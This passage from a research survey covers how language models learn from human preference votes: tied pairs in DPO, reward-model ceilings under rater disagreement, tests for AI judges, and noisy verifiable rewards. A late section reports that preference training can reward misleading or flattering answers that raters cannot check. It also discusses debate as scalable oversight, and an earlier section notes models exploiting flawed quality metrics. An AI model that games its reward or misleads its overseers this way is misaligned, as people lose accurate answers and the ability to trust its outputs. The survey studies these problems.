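Chen and colleagues tested both models on translation and summarization. For translation, they had the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b translate each sentence 32 ways and scored the results against a reference translation with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and for ordinary DPO they recorded the higher-scoring one as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs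 of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO on all the pairs. For each prompt, they then treated the pair with the smallest margin under that model as a tie, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data. To check this choice, they swapped the winners and losers of the tied pairs and trained on the result. The new model won 60.9% of comparisons with human-written summaries, compared with 58.6% before the swap, so the original labels on these pairs were not useful.

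They then trained models with different values of β. The table gives the best score on each measure. COMET is another automatic measure of translation quality. They judged the summaries with a reward model called PairRM.

| Training | Chinese to English, BLEURT | French to English, BLEURT | French to English, COMET | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 74.8 | 85.4 | 37.5% |
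| Clear pairs, ordinary DPO | 67.1 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 71.5% |
| Clear and tied pairs, ordinary DPO | 66.6 | 76.4 | 86.5 | 69.5% |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao-Kupper | 67.1 | 76.6 | 86.1 | 68.0% |
| Clear and tied pairs, Davidson | 67.1 | 76.6 | 86.3 | 71.5% |

(The figure for ordinary DPO on clear Chinese pairs leaves out one run with a score of 67.7, whose translations were three times as long as the references.)

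Chen and colleagues conclude that tied pairs hurt ordinary DPO but not the tie models. The Chinese results support this, but the others are less clear. On summaries, the best Rao-Kupper model did worse than ordinary DPO with the same tied pairs, though with only 256 summaries a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. On French, the tie models scored slightly higher on BLEURT but lower on COMET, and tied pairs had not lowered ordinary DPO's COMET scores. The training pairs were also selected using BLEURT, which does not reliably penalize long, repetitive translations. Seven of the nine Rao-Kupper models for French produced translations at least 20% longer than the references.

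The stronger finding is that the tie models performed better for a given distance from their starting point. Chen and colleagues measured this distance with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the trained model gives every output the same probability as before. On Chinese, ordinary DPO with clear pairs reached its best score at a divergence of about 30, and the tie models matched it at 12 to 13. On summaries, at a divergence of 10 to 12, the tie models won 67% to 68% of comparisons and ordinary DPO with clear pairs won 64%. We would expect the tie models to move less, because the ideal gap of 0 means that every tied pair trains the model to keep the probabilities of two answers in their original proportion. Staying close to the starting point is useful because large departures often mean that a model is exploiting flaws in the measure of quality, as happened with the overlong translations.

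Training on tied pairs also made the models less overconfident about new ties. On 3,980 unseen tied pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs with β at 0.1 gave margins with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13. A margin of 13 implies near certainty, so the model strongly preferred one of two equally good translations, more or less at random. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced the standard deviation to 4.8. With the tie models, it was 1.3 (Rao-Kupper) and 2.0 (Davidson).

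Because the Davidson model is equivalent to half votes, these experiments also test soft labels, which did not worsen results on Chinese or on summaries. Two differences may explain why the PaLM 2 experiments found the opposite. Chen and colleagues softened only the tied pairs and kept hard labels on the clear ones, so the clear pairs still pushed the model to improve. They also tried many values of β and reported the best.

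### Ties in reward models

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) study what a reward model learns when raters who see a tie must still choose, in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that these raters choose at random and that the Rao-Kupper model describes the votes. An ordinary reward model then underestimates the gaps in reward between outputs, even with unlimited data. When the Rao-Kupper tie parameter ν is 3, it learns gaps of 0.77, 1.61 and 3.51 where the true gaps are 1, 2 and 4, and the shortfall never exceeds log(5/3), or about 0.51. Liu and colleagues consider this substantial because the gaps in real preference data are mostly small. They cite an earlier study of the HH dataset in which about 84% of the pairs had average gaps between −0.6 and 2.94.

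The smaller gaps still rank the answers the same way, however, and correctly predict how often raters would pick each answer when forced to choose. They are too small only compared with the gaps in the tie model's scores. The difference matters if a team uses the size of the gap, for example to balance quality against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The assumption that undecided raters choose at random is also doubtful, since people who would press a tie button may still choose better than chance when they have to.

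In practice the error can go the other way. The proof assumes that the reward model is trained on the true vote shares, but most datasets have one vote per pair. With a single vote, training has no stopping point, so it can push a tied pair's scores too far apart. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on a reward model for AI-generated video, likewise reports that the Bradley-Terry rule often gives tied pairs sizable margins. Its Rao-Kupper model keeps those margins near zero, using ν = 5, which gives equally good videos a two-thirds chance of a tie.

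In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied the Rao-Kupper model to DPO for general chat. They built sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, meaning pairs whose answers GPT-4 had scored equally. In one such pair, both answers correctly describe the career of the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois and differ only in order and format, yet a widely used version of the dataset records one as the winner. Guo and colleagues report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO for both Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B.

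They found an advantage even without ties in the data. That part of the gain must come from the threshold, which makes every clear pair affect training more strongly. A higher learning rate or a fixed margin might have the same effect. Their own test set of 1,500 pairs also contained no ties, so they could not use it to check whether the models recognized equally good answers.

All of these ties came from automatic scores. Liu and colleagues used language models to label ties, and they call the lack of human-labeled ties their main limitation. Chen and colleagues also recommend testing on ties that people have identified. MultiPref would allow such a test because it has four human votes per pair and a tie option. A team could train the same model on majority labels, on vote shares, and on individual votes with a tie model, then compare the results with those from dropping the split pairs.

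### When the split comes from taste

If half the raters want the bare number and the other half want the lesson in compound growth, a gap of 0 is the right average, but it doesn't help the model give either group what it wants.

When opinions split unevenly, training can work against the minority's preferences. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained two small models on preference pairs that reflected conflicting opinions. During DPO, the margins for the majority's preferred answers rose, while those for the smallest group's preferred answers started below zero and kept falling.

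In their alternative, the model first names a position, such as a degree of agreement with a statement or a rating for a movie, and then writes a response that fits it. One part of the loss trains the model to choose each position as often as people in the group hold it. The other part is the DPO loss, but it compares responses with the position held fixed, so a vote from someone who disagrees no longer cancels a vote from someone who agrees. In experiments on survey questions from three countries and on Amazon movie reviews, DPO widened the gap between the model's positions and the group's, while this method narrowed it.

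Yao and colleagues needed to know which position each preferred response expressed, and ordinary preference data does not include this. Also, a model that matches the group's distribution by giving the bare number half the time and the lesson half the time gives half of the users the one they didn't want. For length and format, it would be better to ask users what they want or infer it from the conversation, and the same two-step structure could use that information in place of a random position.

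### Matching the treatment to the cause

The right treatment depends on why the votes split, and the evidence is uneven.

| Cause of the split | Treatment | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Record a tie, and train with a tie model or half a vote for each answer | Yes, but with ties from automatic scores (Chen and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) |
| Most raters lean slightly toward one answer | Use the vote share as a soft label in a reward model, or geometric averaging in DPO | Partly, with vote shares from an AI rater (*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*) |
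| Raters miss a real difference | Have an expert correct the label, then train on it as a clear pair | Not on pairs with split human votes |
| Raters have different tastes | Keep individual votes, and train the model to answer according to a stated taste | Yes, with small models and known positions (Yao and colleagues) |
| Raters read the question differently | Rewrite the instructions and collect new votes | No |
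| Some raters click carelessly | Remove or down-weight those raters, or use the noise-corrected loss if the error rate is known and similar on all pairs | Yes for the corrected loss, with artificial errors on clear pairs (Chowdhury and colleagues); reliability weights alone added little on MultiPref |
| Raters have no view but must choose | Offer a tie or "cannot judge" option, and give forced votes little weight | No |

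## How far low agreement limits training on human preferences

If two raters agree on only 63% of pairs, a model trained on their votes is not necessarily limited to 63% accuracy. The limit depends on what the model has to get right: how one more rater will vote, which answer most raters prefer, or which answer is actually better. Low agreement firmly limits how accurately a model can predict single votes. But random disagreement alone does not limit how accurately it can identify the majority's favorite, or how good the trained model can be.

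### Predicting one rater's vote

Suppose the more popular answer in a pair gets a share q of the votes. A model can't predict the next vote more than q of the time, because the best it can do is name the favorite. Two raters agree on the pair with probability q² + (1 − q)². Let m = 2q − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous pair. Over the whole dataset:

A = (1 + average of m²) / 2

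best accuracy = (1 + average of m) / 2

Since m is never above 1, m² is never above m, so the best accuracy is at least A. The average of m also can't exceed the square root of the average of m², which is √(2A − 1). Together:

A ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement between two raters | Lowest possible ceiling on predicting a vote | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 66% |
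| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |

When agreement is 63%, the ceiling can be as low as 63%, as in the all-or-nothing example dataset, or as high as 75.5%, as in the example dataset of mild favorites. The agreement figure is also an estimate. In the Anthropic sample of about 320 examples, its 95% interval is roughly 58% to 68%, so the highest possible ceiling could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

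Accuracy on single votes understates how often a good reward model picks the response most raters prefer. In the dataset of mild favorites, a model that predicts 70% of votes picks the favorite in 89% of pairs. Most of the votes it gets wrong came from raters who disagreed with the majority.

The bound assumes that the model has no information about who is voting. If half the raters always prefer the bare number and half always prefer the lesson, agreement is about 50%, but a model given each rater's habit could predict every vote.

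When a model appears to beat this ceiling, the cause is usually a mistake in the calculation. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes a safeguard for emotion labels that would also work for preferences. The method splits each item's raters into two groups, computes the ceiling from one group and scores the model on the other. If the model still scores above the ceiling, the result is treated as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels leaked into training or that the calculations of the ceiling and the model's score don't match, and never as evidence of superhuman performance.

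### Predicting the majority

The next table shows how a model would score if it knew the favorite in every pair that has one.

| Measure of success | Mild favorites | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Matching one rater's vote | 75.5% | 63% |
| Matching the majority of five votes | 90% | 63% |
| Naming the favorite where there is one | 100% | 100% |

With more votes per pair, the 90% would approach 100%, but the 63% would not change, because chance decides the majority on three quarters of those pairs.

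Some published ceilings mix up these measures. For the five designers in TASTE, Zhu and colleagues treat the average share of raters on the winning side, 0.741, as the natural upper bound for a model that predicts the panel's majority. They regard any accuracy above 0.78 as suspect. But five raters who all guess would average 0.69, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. Five raters in the dataset of mild favorites would average 0.78, yet a model that had never seen the test data could reach 90% accuracy there. Zhu and colleagues also propose a ceiling that assumes no model can beat chance on three-to-two splits, but with mild favorites, the favorite wins 75.5% of those splits. A score above 0.78 is a good reason to look for leaked test data, but it doesn't prove a leak.

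### How many votes find a favorite

Suppose a team wants the majority vote to pick the favorite 95% of the time. By the normal approximation, the number of votes it needs is:

n ≈ 2.7 p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

Identifying a 75.5% favorite takes about 8 votes (9 by exact calculation), and identifying a 55% favorite takes about 270. These numbers are smaller than the ones given earlier for single pairs because the team now assumes that a favorite exists and only needs to find out which answer it is, instead of having to show that there is one.

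Few teams can collect 270 votes on one pair, but a reward model can pool votes across pairs. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs with one vote each, and in every pair the answer that shows its working has a 55% chance of winning. Two raters would agree on 50.5% of these pairs, which almost anyone would report as chance. Yet answers with working would win about 5,500 times, and if raters had no preference, the count would almost always fall within 100 of 5,000. The preference is therefore clear across the whole dataset, though a single pair can't reveal it. In pooled votes on Chatbot Arena, the stronger model likewise kept winning at about the same rate through 2024.

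Pooling works only if the model can detect what the pairs have in common. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a neural reward model's predicted vote probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, even if each answer appears in only one. They add that the model only needs to rank answers correctly, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. The proof shows that noise doesn't prevent learning in principle, but it guarantees little for real datasets. With n comparisons, the error bound shrinks roughly like n^(−s/(s+d)), where s describes how smooth the preferences are and d is the number of values that represent each answer. With s = 2 and d = 2, the exponent is −1/2. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of values, and with d = 2,000 the exponent is about −0.001, so adding comparisons barely lowers the bound.

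Noisy labels increase the amount of data needed for learning. In simulations with a fixed number of comparisons, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the model's choices fell further short of the best ones as the labels became noisier.

Adding votes does not help when raters would choose each answer exactly half the time, because a majority of any size is then luck. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about non-attitudes, arguing that no amount of aggregation recovers a preference that nobody holds. When most raters share an error, adding votes makes the result worse. If nine raters in ten choose the clear calculation that ends at 1,500, a single vote is wrong 90% of the time, a majority of three 97% and a majority of five 99%. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the common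 assumption that errors in human feedback are noise with an average of zero. Such errors would cancel as votes accumulate, but the assumption is false when raters share an error.

### Models that agree with people more than people do

If a model can average out raters' noise, it should agree with a typical rater more often than another rater does. Jin and colleagues found this pattern in the TaP dataset, where six language models and three PhD students judged the same 300 pairs. The students agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs on average, and the models agreed with the students on 83%. The models agreed with one another on 90% to 96%.

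The last figure could mean that the models match the consensus more often than people do, or that they share biases that people don't have. We can check this roughly by ignoring ties and assuming that each rater departs from the consensus independently. Then 93% agreement among models would mean that each model matches the consensus on 96% of the pairs, and 78% agreement among students would mean 88% for each student. A model and a student should therefore agree on 85% of the pairs. The observed 83% is within sampling error of that, so the figures can be explained without much error that only the models share. The check can't rule out errors that the models share with the students. The pairs were also probably easy, because the answers came from 65 models ranging from very small to very large.

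An AI judge's accuracy also depends on how much the raters agree. For UPHELD, described in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers composed dialogues and language models wrote alternative next turns. Five raters judged each alternative's content, style and reasonableness, with an average kappa of 0.33. The table shows how often two versions of an AI judge matched the raters' most common label.

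| Raters who gave the most common label | Raters' own match | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The top row doesn't show that the yes/no judge beats people by 29 points, because guessing yes or no correctly is easier than guessing one of several grades. The labels in that row must come from a scale with more than two options, since five raters answering yes or no always produce a majority of at least three. On the five-point scale, the judge did worse than the raters in every row.

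Subasic and colleagues take the rise in judges' scores from divided to unanimous items as evidence that disagreement measures an item's difficulty. A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that the majority label is unreliable when the vote is close. In the dataset of mild favorites, where every pair is equally hard, a judge that always knew the favorite would match 75.5% of three-to-two majorities, 97% of four-to-one majorities and 99.6% of unanimous ones. A judge's low score on divided items may therefore reflect errors in the majority labels as much as errors by the judge.

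### A test for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the rater who was left out.
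2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the model's. Equal shares count for both.
3. Test whether the model's count, as a proportion of items, is significantly greater than the rater's minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. It is 0.1 if the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.2 if they are experts.
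4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three raters and the model choose answer A, and a fourth rater chooses B. The model beats the fourth rater because it agrees with all three of the others. It ties with each of the others because the model and that rater both match two of the remaining three. A judge that always reproduces the majority vote never scores below any rater, and Calderon and colleagues prove that it is the optimal judge by this measure. The test therefore can't detect when the majority is wrong, and a judge that joins nine in ten raters in choosing 1,500 gets a perfect score.

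They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons described earlier. GPT-4o, the best model there, did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of the items but won against none of the three experts. This is weak evidence against the model because MT-Bench had 120 items with about two votes each, so leaving out one expert usually left a single vote as the standard.

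Many preference datasets can't use this test because each rater judges only a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human votes per item, replaces one with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement, 1 − alpha, grows by less than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt and in 95 (47%) when each model could use its best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

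On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human raters somewhat more than they agreed with each other. Alpha among people was 0.28, and it rose to 0.33 when the model replaced one of three raters. Two of the three pairs of raters then include the model, so its alpha with a typical human rater must be about 0.36.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree, because even a model that answers at random can pass. Such a model leaves only one of the three pairings informative, so it lowers alpha by two thirds. The test permits a loss of 0.1 × (1 − alpha), which is larger than the random model's loss whenever human alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random models began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Most of their preference datasets for AI-generated content had an alpha below 0.2, the minimum they recommend for using the test.

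CIFAR-10H contains human labels for small photos whose correct labels are known, so it can be used to check whether models that pass the test are also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people were right about 94% of the time on these photos, so matching them was nearly the same as being right. On questions where most raters make the same mistake, the test would favor models that make it too.

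### Whether preferences run out as models surpass their raters

None of these scores is enough to predict how good a trained model can become. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Accuracy at predicting votes also doesn't measure qualities that voters can't see.

The argument that preference-based training has a limit rests on these qualities that raters can't see. Jain and colleagues argue that once models surpass people's ability to evaluate them, feedback may reward answers that only look good, such as misleading or flattering ones. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that raters may also mark down correct answers they can't follow, which would train a model to withhold such answers. An experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the first concern. Raters approved more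 wrong answers after preference-based training, even though the models were weak by today's standards.

This argument is about correctness and has much less force for taste. If users want a shorter answer or a warmer tone, their preference is the standard, and a model can outdo its raters only by predicting that preference more accurately.

A model can be correct more often than the people it learns from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The gain came from choosing the moves with the highest predicted probability instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probability. Suppose each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes different mistakes from the others. A model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time, but a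 model that always plays their most common move finds it every time.

Favoring the most common move removes only mistakes that differ from player to player. A blunder that most players make is itself the most common move, so it remains. The chess model also learned from moves rather than judgments, so the result applies to human preferences only by analogy.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can learn from several experts. In skill selection, the model follows different experts on different subjects, as a reward model might learn about drug doses from doctors and about code from programmers. In skill generalization, it combines what several experts know to do something none of them could. Selection alone can't take a model beyond the best rater on each subject, but denoising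 and generalization can. Abreu and colleagues found, using simulated experts, that diverse data helps, which is a reason to recruit raters with different backgrounds even if they agree less.

Others want to strengthen the raters. Recchia and colleagues describe several proposals, including recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on human preferences help supervise more capable ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system. Success still fell in all four games as the system grew stronger. Jain and colleagues cite earlier findings that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Trustworthy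 Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and considers it too early to rank these methods for AI agents in practical use.

Help of this kind therefore postpones the problem, but nobody has shown that it removes it. The limit will probably appear first as a need for more labels. Under the noise correction described earlier, raters who are right 60% of the time must supply 25 times as many labels as perfect raters, and those who are right 51% of the time must supply 2,500 times as many. If raters are right less than half the time, training on their votes favors the worse outputs.

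Raters' reliability differs by type of question, so their preferences can stop being useful for training on proofs while they still work for travel advice. A team can watch for this by repeating its test of raters on answers of known quality with each new model and reporting the results by subject.

### Checkable rewards and rubrics

A team can train without human votes when a program can check the result. *Mirage or Method?* reports that rewards based on correct answers beat every alternative tested, including majority voting among a model's own answers, across two model families and every type of task in the study.

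Rewards from automatic checks are imperfect too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that math checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model and an automatic checker agreed on 85% to 90% of math solutions. The checker accepted some of the others that the teacher rejected, as we would expect when bad reasoning leads to a correct answer.

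In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues work out when such errors matter. They define J as the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If J is positive, noise mostly slows learning. If J is zero, the model learns nothing about correctness, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Their experiments on programming tasks, using artificial checking errors, reproduced the boundary at zero. For a rater who judges right and wrong answers with the same reliability r, J is 2r − 1, which is zero when r is 0.5, the same boundary that limits preferences. A checker with a positive J overall can still have a negative J on a particular type of problem.

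In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards on math problems, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the rewards were correct. But it also rose above 70% when they rewarded only phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from abilities the model already had, so the experiment is weaker evidence about learning something new from noisy rewards. *Mirage or Method?* likewise found that models tolerate noise well only on tasks that suit them.

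In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenge the stronger claim that models can learn to reason from entirely wrong labels. They found that the supposedly wrong data in earlier studies included correct labels, and that training on truly wrong labels did significant damage. This doesn't contradict the 72%, because randomly reversed rewards still favor correct answers on average. Zhu and Kang took most of their wrong labels from other models' answers, and models' mistakes are often systematic, as raters' shared errors are. Random errors are also easier to correct. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses separate data with known answers to estimate how often correct answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked correct, then adjusts the training to compensate.

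For work that no program can check, the closest substitute is a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. People write the list once, and a person or a model then checks each answer against it. Raters who would overlook two swapped digits could still write "the last row gives the correct population." But a rubric can leave out what matters most, and a model can meet most of the items without producing acceptable work, as in the Epoch AI project described earlier. None of the experiments covered here compares a model trained on rubrics with one trained on votes for the same prompts, so it is unclear how much rubrics would raise the highest quality that training can reach.

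*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such methods change where human intent enters the process but do not remove it. People still choose the objectives, starting tasks and evaluators, and carry out occasional audits. Raters who want different things from an answer will also disagree about the rubric, and a team would have to settle that disagreement before training begins.
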